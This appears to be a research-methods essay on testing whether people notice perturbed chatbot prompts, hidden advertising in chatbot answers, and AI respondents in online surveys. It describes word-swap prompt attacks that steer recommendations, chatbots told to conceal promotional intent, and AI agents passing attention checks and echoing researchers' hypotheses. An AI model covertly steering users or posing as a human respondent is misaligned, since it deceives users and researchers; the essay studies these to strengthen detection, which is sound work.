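Half of the marking task was to look for "inappropriate expression", and some of the texts were toxic comments. A worker who marked a swear word may have objected to the swearing, whether or not TextBugger had misspelled it. Without a count of marks on correctly spelled, unaltered words, we can't distinguish these objections from noticed misspellings.

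Readers found spaces inserted into words most easily, followed by characters replaced with lookalikes. Word replacements were the hardest to find. Seven years later, *Breaking the Reviewer* also found, with different texts and a different task, that readers notice damaged spelling and punctuation but often miss plausible synonyms. Study designers can therefore rely on this pattern more than on any single percentage.

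### Advertisements hidden in answers

Prompt attacks matter because of the answers they produce, and researchers have recently begun to test whether people notice when a chatbot's answer serves someone else's interests. The best-studied case is hidden advertising. In these experiments, the researchers instruct the chatbot to promote something, so no outsider has tampered with the prompt, but users similarly have to detect a hidden influence on the answer.

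*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book, most with a chatbot's help. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as writing and planning. *A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR* (Zelch, Hagen and Potthast, 2024) showed 175 people search answers to which a model had added brand names.

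| Study | What participants saw | What counted as noticing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | A chatbot instructed to promote certain books | Reporting any bias or steering | 22.3% |
| Salvi and colleagues | The same, with instructions to hide its intent | Reporting any bias or steering | 14.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | Advertisements in almost every relevant answer | Noticing products or brands | 67–88%, depending on the group |
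| Tang and colleagues | The same, with a "Sponsored" label | Noticing the label | about 50% |
| Zelch and colleagues | Brand names in answers to search queries | Mentioning advertising in a free comment | 34% |

The share of readers who noticed ranges from 15 to 88 percent. Some of that variation comes from how blatant the advertising was, but much of it comes from which question readers were asked.

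In their abstract, Salvi and colleagues report an even lower number, a "detection accuracy" below 10 percent when the model hid its intent. They asked people who had reported bias to name the promoted books, calculated the proportion of named books that were sponsored, and scored everyone who had reported no bias as zero. The figure therefore reflects both whether people noticed bias and whether they could identify the promoted books. Among the few people who did report bias, the accuracy was 68.0 percent, well above the 20 percent expected from random naming.

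The 14.6 percent figure alone does not show that anyone noticed the hidden persuasion, because every group saw sponsored books and the experiment therefore could not measure the false alarm rate. The nearest thing to a baseline is a group whose chatbot listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally. Its detection accuracy was 3.6 percent overall and 37.6 percent among those who reported bias, which implies that about 10 percent reported bias. By this comparison, the hidden persuasion raised the reporting rate by around 5 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part a few weeks apart and some of the 10 percent had probably noticed the favourable placement.

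In another group, Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label next to each one. Detection accuracy rose to only 35.1 percent. It is hard to believe that two thirds of these participants overlooked both the warning and the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to bias in the chatbot's advice. If so, answers to the question about bias also understate what people noticed in the other groups, and the abstract's description of the hidden version as "nearly invisible" is too strong.

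In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, most people noticed the brands, but fewer thought they were advertising. One participant wrote, "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored". A yes/no question about "noticing the ad" would count this person as either having noticed it or not, depending on how they understood the question.

The paper's introduction states that 49.15 percent of participants did not notice any ads even with a disclosure, but the results section shows that this is the share who overlooked the "Sponsored" label. They may well have noticed the ads themselves. The abstract also states that participants struggled to detect ads, based partly on a question about whether they believed they could. About 35 percent thought they could, about 35 percent thought they could not, and the rest said it depended. These answers measure confidence, and they include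 people whose chatbot had shown no ads.

Zelch and colleagues came closest to testing unprepared readers. Participants rated how informative and coherent an answer was, and could leave a comment, before they learned about the advertising. By then, 60 of the 175 (34 percent, 95 percent interval 27 to 41 percent) had mentioned it, for example by writing that "the final line about Samsung feels like it is an advertisement".

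The presentation of the study sums this up as advertising that people often do not recognise. That's fair, but 34 percent is the share of participants who commented on the advertising, and more may have noticed it without commenting. Participants probably rated about three texts each, so the chance that a given advertisement drew a comment was lower than 34 percent. That chance also varied by text. An answer about dinner parties that named around ten brands drew complaints from several readers, while an answer about what to watch drew praise for catering to different genres. After the disclosure, all five readers of the second answer listed Netflix as advertised, but only three listed Samsung.

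None of the three studies reports how often people make the same complaint about answers without advertising. This is a serious gap because ordinary chatbot answers also mention Netflix and LinkedIn, and some people suspect advertising everywhere.

### Why an answer is harder to test than a prompt

Unlike a model's answer, a perturbed prompt is a fixed text that differs from its single base text in a few known words, and every participant can see the same pair.

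A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In the console example from Lin and colleagues, 51.8 percent of answers to the perturbed prompt mentioned Xbox near the start, compared with 18.9 percent of answers to the base prompt. A participant who reads one answer to the perturbed prompt therefore has almost an even chance of getting one that doesn't mention Xbox early on and may contain nothing to notice.

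Only some answers in each group open with Xbox, which dilutes any difference the study is trying to measure. Suppose that 30 percent of people suspect bias when an answer opens with Xbox and 10 percent suspect it otherwise, a 20-point effect. Averaged over all answers, the two groups would report bias at rates of 20.4 and 13.8 percent, a gap of less than 7 points that would fit inside a 10-point margin. The study could then declare the two sets of answers equivalent even though readers react strongly to the promotion the attacker wanted. That conclusion might be right for the average user, but it would not show that people cannot see the promotion when it happens.

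Saving one answer from each prompt and showing it to everyone removes the randomness, but the study then compares two particular answers rather than the prompts themselves. If the saved answer to the base prompt is clumsy, the perturbed prompt looks good by accident.

An altered response has no original to compare it with, so researchers also can't use some of the better questions, such as asking readers to mark the altered words. They can show readers two answers side by side and ask whether they are the same, but readers will always say no, because even two answers to the same prompt would differ in nearly every sentence.

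Readers may also miss manipulation because it is in the text about competing products. Salvi and colleagues found that their chatbots almost always praised the sponsored books, but the two tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding warnings to the descriptions of the other books and describing those books flatly. A reader looking for pushy language would examine the enthusiastic description of the sponsored book and could overlook both tactics. When told to be subtle, the models mostly stopped writing flat descriptions but kept many of the warnings.

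Perturbing the prompt makes answers that recommend an Xbox more common, but any one of them may be accurate, well written and word for word what the base prompt could have produced. Even a skilled reader cannot detect a change in frequency from one answer. Someone who flagged every answer with an early mention of Xbox would reach a d' of about 0.93, but would have to know in advance to watch for Xbox.

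Readers also disagree about whether a recommendation needs an explanation. Zelch and colleagues' participants read a recipe that included Maggi seasoning. One thought the brand name did not seem forced because "it's required as part of the recipe", while another called it "an obvious advert". When a word is swapped, a researcher knows which readers are right about what changed, but these two saw the same brand name and disagreed about why it was there.

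A study of answers needs many answers from each prompt. It must also distinguish whether people suspect a biased answer when they see one from whether they would discover the bias over repeated use. Testing the second requires showing each participant several answers.

Very large samples can compensate for the random variation in a chatbot's answers. SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method published in *Nature* in 2024, watermarks answers by slightly steering the choice of words so that software can later recognise the text. It is a useful comparison because it makes small changes throughout answers that vary anyway. The researchers collected user feedback on nearly 20 million live answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, with and without the watermark, and found no loss of quality.

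If half of the 20 million answers had a watermark and users gave a thumbs-down to 1 percent of answers, the 95 percent interval for the difference would extend less than 0.01 percentage points in either direction, compared with 24 points in the imaginary study with 20 readers per prompt. With 20 million answers, "no significant difference" comes close to meaning that any average difference is tiny. But this is a difference in how often users approve or disapprove of an answer. The users did not know about the comparison, saw one version of each answer, and never had to say whether anything about the wording seemed odd.

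## Choosing texts, participants and control conditions

An attack program can generate thousands of perturbed prompts, but a study can show readers only a few dozen. The conclusions the study can support depend on how the researcher chooses which prompts to show.

Pairs drawn at random from everything the program produced support a claim about its typical output. Pairs that shift the model's answers most support a claim about the prompts an attacker would most like to use, and they are a harder test of whether changes go unnoticed if larger shifts require odder wording. The researcher can also keep only the pairs that read naturally. This is realistic because an attacker can screen prompts too, but it supports only the claim that someone who screens prompts in this way can find some that readers do not notice. The paper then has to report how strongly those same pairs shift the model's answers.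 If the shift is measured on the strongest pairs and the noticing rate on the most natural ones, there may be no prompts that achieve both results.

When human readers screen perturbed prompts, some prompts can pass by chance. Suppose that each of 100 prompts seems odd to 20 percent of readers, and that ten pilot readers look at each prompt. About 11 prompts will draw no complaints (0.8¹⁰ is 0.107). If a researcher keeps only those 11, each will still seem odd to about 20 percent of new readers. The main study therefore needs readers who took no part in the screening, and its results must exclude the pilot answers.

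A clumsy base text makes a clumsy swap harder to notice, so the base texts should be about as polished as the prompts users encounter. A study needs more than one pair of original and altered texts, because texts differ just as readers do, and the analysis has to account for that.

### One version per reader, or both

In a between-subjects design, each reader sees either base texts or perturbed texts. In a within-subjects design, each reader judges some of both. The within-subjects design needs far fewer people, because a habitual complainer complains about both kinds of text and the complaints cancel out. For ratings with the same spread in both conditions, the numbers of readers needed for equal precision are related by

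N(within) = N(between) × (1 − ρ) / 2,

where ρ is the correlation between a reader's two ratings. If ρ is 0.5, 100 readers do the work of 400.

In a within-subjects design, however, someone who has just read "diverse gaming options" and then sees "dissimilar gaming options" knows what the study is about. The design therefore cannot test a claim about unsuspecting readers.

Readers who know that they are looking for alterations can judge many texts, but they still shouldn't see both versions of the same one. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave every reader 30 articles by human authors and 30 that a language model had written for the same titles, in random order, without revealing that the articles came in pairs. Hiding the pairing can work when the articles were written separately, but it would hardly work for two prompts that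 differ in three words.

The usual solution is counterbalancing. With 20 pairs, half the readers see the base versions of pairs 1 to 10 and the perturbed versions of pairs 11 to 20, and the other half see the reverse. Every text is then tested in both versions, but no reader sees both versions of the same text. Giving each reader a new random order keeps fatigue or growing suspicion from consistently affecting some texts more than others.

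Real users decide how long to look at a prompt, so the study should let readers move on when they like and record how long they took. A short time limit makes every alteration harder to see, which favours the claim that alterations are invisible. The ten-second minimum in the shopping study by Lin and colleagues makes them easier to see if people spend the ten seconds reading, but it only guarantees that the text stays on the screen.

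Researchers studying unsuspecting readers have to withhold the study's purpose, but their cover story can be true. "We want to know how people choose prompts for a chatbot" is true but incomplete. In the debriefing, the researcher tells participants which words a program changed and why the purpose was withheld, and lets them withdraw their answers. Just before the debriefing is a good time to ask participants what they thought the study was about. Those who guess correctly were no longer unsuspecting, but some of them guessed because they noticed the alteration, so excluding them all would remove readers the study is trying to count.

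### Who does the reading

Crowdsourcing workers are cheap and quick to recruit, but they may never have used a prompt library. To support a claim about a product's users, researchers need to test actual users, such as the eBook readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. The much broader claim that "humans" cannot see the change requires testing the readers most likely to notice it.

Russell and colleagues' study shows how much the choice of participants can matter. They first asked five people to sort 60 articles into human-written and AI-written. Four of the five either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing, and they performed about as well as guessing. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and got almost everything right. They then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth person's, who did similarly well on the same articles.

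| Readers | AI articles flagged | Human articles flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who did not write with language models | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.13 |
| Five who often did | 92.7% | 3.3% | 3.3 |

(The paper's own figures for human articles differ slightly from place to place, but not by enough to matter.)

A researcher who had tested only the first four would have reported that readers cannot recognise AI-written articles. Asking them how sure they were would not have helped, since their confidence averaged 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.39. Their null result was also weak. If we treat their 240 judgments as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two flagging rates runs from about −8 to +18 points, which is "undecided" by a 10-point margin.

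The experts' advantage came from knowing what to look for. The novices took fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine, and correct grammar as a sign of a human. The experts knew particular words that chatbots overuse, and that people make more grammatical mistakes than chatbots.

An expert's knowledge can be narrow. One expert, who had never used Claude, caught fewer AI articles than before when Claude wrote them, and flagged 30 percent of the human articles as AI-written. Another caught 93 percent of paraphrased AI articles, but only 17 percent of articles by o1-Pro, a newer model, and none of the o1-Pro articles revised to sound more human. The majority vote of the five experts was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, so neither failure is visible from the vote alone. A study with a skilled panel should publish each reader's results.

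The study by Russell and colleagues shows that a null result among novices need not hold for skilled readers, even when the difference between the texts is large. It does not show that frequent chatbot users would spot three swapped adjectives. A whole AI-written article contains far more clues, and the researchers chose four of their experts because they resembled a top scorer. Copy editors may be the better experts for word swaps.

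An average over ordinary users can hide skilled readers too. If 5 percent of a website's visitors are as good as these experts and the rest cannot tell the texts apart, the average difference in flagging rates is 0.05 × 89.4, or about 4.5 points, which fits inside a 10-point margin. Yet those skilled visitors could expose the prompt if they were looking for alterations, and a single complaint may be enough to get it taken down. A small panel of skilled readers is worth running alongside the main sample and reporting separately.

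### Why careless readers favour the attacker

Paid participants do not always read the texts they judge. Russell and colleagues had theirs write a paragraph explaining every judgment, partly because crowd workers in an earlier study had spent only seconds on long texts.

Suppose that among attentive readers 10 percent find the base text odd and 25 percent find the perturbed text odd, a difference of 15 points. Now suppose that 40 percent of the sample answers without reading. Their answers cannot depend on a text they have not read, so they contribute a difference of zero, and the study observes

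0.60 × 15 + 0.40 × 0 = 9 points.

The difference has shrunk from 15 points, well outside a 10-point margin, to 9 points, which is inside it. Like low power, this hurts a researcher who hopes to find a difference and helps one who hopes to find equivalence.

Whether the whole interval also fits inside the margin depends partly on how people answer when they haven't read the text. The next table keeps the same attentive readers and assumes 400 participants per group.

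| Share of careless readers, and what they do | Base text flagged | Perturbed text flagged | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 15 (9.8 to 20.2) |
| 40%, answer at random | 26% | 35% | 9 (2.6 to 15.4) |
| 40%, always answer "no" | 6% | 15% | 9 (4.8 to 13.2) |
| 60%, answer at random | 34% | 40% | 6 (−0.7 to 12.7) |
| 60%, always answer "no" | 4% | 10% | 6 (2.5 to 9.5) |

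People who answer at random shrink the difference but widen the interval, so the study tends to be inconclusive. People who always click "no" shrink both the difference and the interval. In the last row, the texts would pass the equivalence test even though attentive readers' answers about them differ by 15 points.

Sixty percent is a large share of careless readers, but a smaller share can also produce a false finding of equivalence when the true difference is closer to the margin. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around a biased estimate. With 1,000 participants per group, if 40 percent always answered "no", a true difference of 12 points would appear as 7.2, with an interval from 4.6 to 9.8.

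### A third group that has to notice

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, because companies often want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. FDA's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference demonstrates this ability, but a trial that finds none generally hasn't shown that it could have detected one.

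FDA also describes how this affects incentives. Researchers have a strong reason to run a careful trial when they want to show a difference, but may have a much weaker one when they want to show that there is none. (They still have a reason to avoid errors that add variance and widen the interval, like those from the people in the table who answer at random.) The guideline lists patients who do not take the drug and patients who do not respond to it among the things that can make a trial less able to detect a difference. In a study of noticing, these correspond to participants who do not read the texts and participants who lack the skill to notice the alterations.

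The E10 guidance is from 2001 but still current. In its draft guideline on equivalence trials, EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, tells readers to follow E10 as well.

Past trials can support a claim of assay sensitivity, meaning that a trial is able to detect an effect, if similar trials regularly detected a known effect and the new trial was conducted just as well. This support is weak for antidepressants, which work, according to FDA, although even well-controlled trials do not regularly show them beating a placebo. Studies of whether people notice altered text have hardly any history to use because their questions, texts and readers differ so much. The better option is FDA's three-arm trial, which compares the new drug, an established drug and a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect.

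For the console prompt, the three arms would look like this.

| Arm | What readers see | What the result has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Base | "Diverse gaming options" | None required; this arm supplies the false alarm rate |
| Perturbed | "Dissimilar gaming options" and the other two swaps | Difference from base entirely inside the equivalence margin |
| Obviously altered | For example, "top-notch drawings" and "hardcore gamblers" | Difference from base entirely above the margin, and close to what attentive readers produce |

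The obviously altered arm is the positive control. If participants don't notice those alterations, the study is inconclusive, however similar the results in the other two arms are.

A significant difference between the positive control and the base text is not enough, because it can appear even when many participants don't read the texts. Suppose that in a pilot where the researcher can see that people are reading, 60 percent object to the obviously altered prompt and 10 percent to the base text, a difference of 50 points. Online, 40 percent of participants click "no" without reading, and the two rates fall to 36 and 6 percent. With 100 readers in the control arm and 400 in the base arm, the interval for the difference runs from about 20 to 40 points. This is entirely above the 10-point margin, so the control appears to work. But the same inattention would shrink a 15-point difference to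 9 points, which is below the margin.

The researcher should therefore also require, before collecting data, that the positive control reach most of the difference seen in the pilot. If the requirement is 80 percent, the online difference must be at least 40 of the pilot's 50 points, and this study fails with 30. Dividing 30 by 50 also gives an estimate of the share of participants who read the text, 0.6, and dividing the 9-point difference by 0.6 recovers the original 15.

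That correction works only if careless people overlook all alterations equally. People who skim notice blatant alterations but miss subtle ones, so a blatant control makes the sample look more attentive than it is. Redgrave and Czajka's participants did well on the strongest changes to photographs and badly on the weakest. If the attack is a word swap, the control should be one too, since misspellings are easier to see, and it should be no more obvious than necessary. If the budget allows a fourth arm, it can use a milder alteration that the pilot readers noticed only a little more often than the margin allows.

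### Attention checks and who gets excluded

An attention check is a question with a known right answer, such as "Choose 'strongly disagree' to show that you are reading". Such checks catch some careless people, but failing one is weak evidence of carelessness because careful people sometimes fail too. The psychologist Justin Sulik, interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, expects 5 to 10 percent of online data to be junk, depending on the platform, but warns that people who are trying hard also have momentary lapses.

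Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested trap questions, a commercial prescreening system and matching against voter records as ways to screen out bogus respondents in a survey of 11,114 American adults. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no method reliably solved the problem, and matching against voter records increased the error because it also removed genuine respondents.

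Some checks also target the wrong people for an equivalence study. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, suggests asking about impossible events, such as a meal at a fictional restaurant. This catches people who say yes to everything but misses those who say no to everything, who pose the greatest risk to an equivalence study.

Timing an attention check is also difficult. A trap question before the text warns participants that the study contains tricks, so they may read the prompt more suspiciously than a shopper would. If the check comes after the text, the results may depend on which version participants saw, since an odd phrase might slow some readers down and make them concentrate. A reasonable compromise is to ask, after the main questions, what kind of product the prompt was about. Anybody who read the prompt can answer, and none of the swaps changes the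 answer.

Researchers should decide beforehand who will be excluded for failing a study's checks. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), two of 200 participants each failed one of three attention checks, and the researchers kept both after judging their other answers to be sound. That was probably right, and two people could hardly have changed the results. But deciding case by case is risky when researchers hope to show equivalence, because they could exclude a borderline participant who complained about the perturbed text on the grounds that the complaint seemed careless. The FDA warns that knowing which treatment a patient received can influence whether that patient's results are included in the analysis.

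A safe rule could be to exclude anyone who fails two of three checks or names the wrong product. The researcher publishes the rule in advance, applies it without knowing who saw which text, and reports how many people it removed from each arm. The paper should also include the results without any exclusions, so readers can see whether the texts are equivalent in only one version of the analysis.

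### When the participant is a machine

Attention checks may not screen out AI respondents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention-check trials. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. In a study meant to show that readers don't notice altered text, such a respondent would report noticing nothing.

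This shows what is possible, not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing the checks in a survey is much easier than keeping up a credible account on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also want researchers to distinguish automated agents from people who ask a chatbot for help. (The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific, a recruitment platform, and another used to advise it.)

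Estimates of how common AI agents are vary considerably. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in 1 percent or less on every other platform. The detected agents looked more like scripted bots than chatbots. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the detector. It also reports Westwood's objection that outsiders cannot check the detector. In its trial run, the detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by humans, but this result is compatible with error rates of up to about 3 percent for each group.

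Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found more cause for concern in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Between 6 and 41 percent of participants on seven platforms failed their tests for AI, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been careless humans, who are presumably rarer when a researcher is in the room. The two studies agree that the platform matters a great deal. If every agent answered "no", a 15-point difference would shrink to 14.9 points if agents made up 1 percent of the sample, and to 8.9 points if they made up 41 percent.

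Participants may also get help from a chatbot. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded keystrokes in three studies on Prolific with 928 participants. About 9 percent submitted text that they had apparently not typed themselves. In simulations, that much undetected cheating shrank effects by 10 percent.

The most direct evidence, from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), is more reassuring. The study compared the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records on the platform. Although 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they used it for only 1 percent of their 712,930 submissions, and 5 percent of the workers made 64 percent of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. The true rate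 could be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not see. It could also be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

A low average rate of AI use is only partly reassuring for a study of noticing, because AI use varies with the task. Participants can easily paste a question like "Does anything about this text stand out?" into a chatbot. Closed questions are not safe either, since about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and Prolific's own detector screens only open-ended ones. Forbidding AI is worth doing but does not deter much, as workers were paid for all 60 submissions in which they had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions.

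Written explanations have also lost some of their value. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), careful, coherent answers are no longer a reliable sign of good data.

Researchers can combine several technical checks. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used Prolific's authenticity check, a reCAPTCHA score and a test for disguised locations. Among about 1,800 American participants, the authenticity check indicated no bots, while reCAPTCHA flagged 15 people. Even this small disagreement is a reason to decide in advance which flag leads to exclusion. Video checks may work better than text checks. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an experiment by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98 percent of Prolific participants passed a video check that only 17 percent of AI agents passed.

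On most platforms, poor answers from humans are still a larger problem than AI agents or AI help. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform had an effect several times larger than either. When Litman's team investigated low-quality accounts on Mechanical Turk, they found people abroad who knew little English and filled in surveys for money. Such participants will not notice that a phrase like "dissimilar gaming options" is odd.

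The positive control would identify these participants, because they would overlook "top-notch drawings" too. It would not identify a chatbot, which processes every word and can easily flag an obvious alteration. It is unclear whether a chatbot would report the subtle swap more or less often than people do, so its answers could create or hide a difference. The researcher therefore has to screen out chatbots at recruitment.

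## Setting the largest difference that still counts as equivalent

The imaginary console studies used an arbitrary equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. In an equivalence test with a 5 percent error rate, texts count as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval fits inside the margin. In the largest of those studies, with 400 readers per prompt, that interval runs from about −2.6 to +4.6 points. The texts are therefore equivalent with a margin of 10 or 5 points, but the same data are inconclusive with a margin of 3.

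A researcher who sees the interval first can therefore always find a margin wide enough to declare equivalence. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, give the extreme example of someone who obtains an interval from −0.2 to 0.5 and then sets the margin at 0.51. Anyone who does this will declare equivalence every time, however large the true difference is, so the error rate is no longer limited to 5 percent. In the paper's simulations, the error rate rose with the correlation between the margin and the data. Even a slight adjustment to the margin after seeing the results raises the error rate, though by less than choosing the margin to fit the interval.

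The margin must not depend on the data, and an established standard can ensure this even after the study is over. Campbell and Gustafson describe a trial of an inhaled insulin whose sponsor had not set a margin for showing that the drug was no worse than the alternative. The FDA's statistician applied the usual margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a measure of blood sugar, and the interval ended at 0.3, within that margin. There is no usual margin for noticing altered prompts, so a researcher has to commit to one before collecting data.

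A margin set before the data are collected can still be too wide. Two trials of ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, met a prespecified margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and related events. The FDA's advisers judged that margin too wide, and the agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of concerns about liver damage.

Researchers seldom justify their margins at all. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, cite a review of 122 equivalence studies in psychology, of which only 23 gave a justification. They suspect that some researchers ran the equivalence test only after an ordinary test had come out non-significant. The task isn't hopeless, though. In a conference poster, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) reported that most of 57 memory researchers could name a smallest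 effect size of interest, the smallest difference that would matter, when they had suitable materials to work from. (Naming a value is easier than defending it.)

### Working back from the consequences

The best way to set a margin is to ask how large a difference would have to be to change someone's decision. Isager and Fitzgerald imagine a company testing a sales tactic. The company will ban the tactic if it costs a branch more than $10,000 a month, make it compulsory if it earns a branch more than that, and otherwise let branches choose. This puts the margins at a $10,000 loss and a $10,000 gain, though the example doesn't explain why the company chose that amount.

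For an altered prompt, the consequences depend on how many people read it. If each reader independently has a probability p of noticing, the probability that at least one of n readers notices is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Readers who notice the alteration | At least one of 50 | At least one of 500 | At least one of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
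| 2% | 63.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a single complaint is enough to defeat an attack, even a 1 percent noticing rate is too high. To keep the risk of a complaint below 5 percent with 500 readers, the rate must be no higher than about 0.01 percent, or one reader in 10,000. Showing this would take about 29,000 participants, none of whom noticed anything, so an ordinary user study can't support a claim that nobody will ever notice.

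Another attacker may only need most readers to stay unaware. If 10 percent of readers object to the base text, a margin of 20 percentage points still leaves at least 70 percent who see nothing wrong. That margin is about 2,000 times as wide as the one for the attacker who fears a single complaint, so evidence could support "readers do not notice" for this attacker without supporting it for the other.

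The figures in the table are calculated using independent chances of noticing. Independence is a reasonable assumption for different people who don't talk to each other, but doubtful for one person who sees a prompt repeatedly. A 2 percent chance per exposure becomes about 64 percent over 50 exposures only if the exposures are independent. If 2 percent of people spot "dissimilar gaming options" the first time they see it and the rest never do, someone who sees it 50 times still has a 2 percent chance of noticing.

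It also leaves out complaints about the base text. If 10 percent of readers find an unaltered prompt odd, 500 readers will produce about 50 complaints, and one more gives the prompt-suggestion service no reason to act. The attacker then has to fear a complaint that identifies the problem, or an unusually large number of complaints. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 7. Suppose the service investigates any prompt that draws more than 63 complaints, roughly two standard deviations above the average. An alteration that raises the complaint rate by 10 percentage points produces about 100 complaints and is almost certain to trigger an investigation. One that raises it by 1 point produces about 55 and usually won't. The chance of an investigation is about even at 2.7 points, so the margin for this attacker should be smaller than that. With 5,000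 readers, the same rule lowers this limit to 0.85 points.

This approach requires the researcher to state who the attacker is and what would stop them. Its weakness is that it needs numbers, and few outsiders know how many complaints a service receives or what it does with them.

### Asking readers what counts as a difference

The consequences of a difference in ratings are harder to work out, because nobody knows what follows when a prompt's clarity drops by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The researcher can instead ask readers how large a change has to be before they would call it a difference.

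Anvari and Lakens, in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, estimated the smallest change in mood that people notice. They had 775 people rate their feelings on five-point scales twice, a few days apart. The second time, participants also answered an anchor question about whether they felt much less positive, a little less positive, the same, a little more positive or much more positive than before. Ratings rose by 0.08 points on average among people who answered "a little more" and fell by 0.18 among those who answered "the same". Because ratings tend to drop when people repeat a questionnaire, the estimate is the difference between the two groups, 0.26 points. The difference between the "a little less" and "the same" groups was 0.39, so an equivalence margin based on these answers would be wider below zero than above it.

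Anvari and Lakens also describe a version for comparing objects, such as photographs of faces, which would suit texts. Readers would rate a set of ordinary prompts for clarity, then see them in pairs and say whether one was a little clearer, much clearer or neither. The margin would be the average rating gap in the "a little clearer" pairs, minus any gap in the "neither" pairs. Readers would not have to rely on memory, because both prompts are on the screen. This step should exclude the attack's own pairs, because otherwise the margin will depend on the effect it is used to judge.

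Anchors are attractive because readers set the standard, rather than a researcher who hopes for a particular result. But people's answers to the anchor question correlated only moderately with the changes in their ratings (0.47 and 0.42), below the 0.5 that one guideline requires. A more serious problem for a study of noticing is that the anchor describes one person's experience, while the equivalence test compares averages. If one reader in ten finds the perturbed prompt two points less clear and the others see no difference, the average falls by only 0.2, which is within a margin of 0.3. Anchors are therefore better suited to ratings of quality than to claims about how many people notice.

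Some measures have a just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that people can reliably perceive. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes a study of whether women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle as a signal to men. The faces did redden, but too little for men to see, which refuted the hypothesis. Unlike redness, the oddness of a sentence isn't a single physical quantity that a camera can measure, so altered text has no such ready-made threshold.

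### Comparing ordinary texts with each other

Some unaltered prompts sound odder than others because people write differently. A researcher could collect ten unaltered requests for a games console, show each to 100 readers, and base the margin on how much the noticing rate varies between prompts. This fits the attacker's usual claim well, since a perturbed prompt only has to pass for an ordinary one. Li and colleagues applied the idea informally when they compared the typos their program added with those already in the texts.

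Part of the observed spread is due to chance and has to be removed. Suppose the ten noticing rates average 10 percent and have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 readers per prompt, sampling error alone produces a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the real standard deviation is √(5² − 3²), or about 4 points. With a 4-point margin, equivalence would then mean that the alteration changes the noticing rate by no more than a typical difference in wording does.

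The margin depends heavily on which texts the researcher counts as ordinary. It will be wider if the texts are full of clumsy prompts than if they are carefully edited. The spread also shows only how much ordinary texts vary, which may be more than an attacker can change a text without being caught. Four points, for example, is well above the 2.7 at which the hypothetical service has an even chance of investigating.

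### Why earlier studies and budgets make weak margins

Researchers who repeat an earlier experiment sometimes set the margin at the effect that the original study had only a 33 percent chance of detecting. For an original study with 30 participants per group, that is 0.40 standard deviations. If a large new study rules out an effect of that size, the original study was too small to have reliably detected whatever effect remains. This is a fair way to challenge a published finding, but the margin depends only on the original study's sample size. A smaller original study gives a wider margin, so it would be easiest to claim that people don't notice altered prompts and responses where the earlier studies were smallest.

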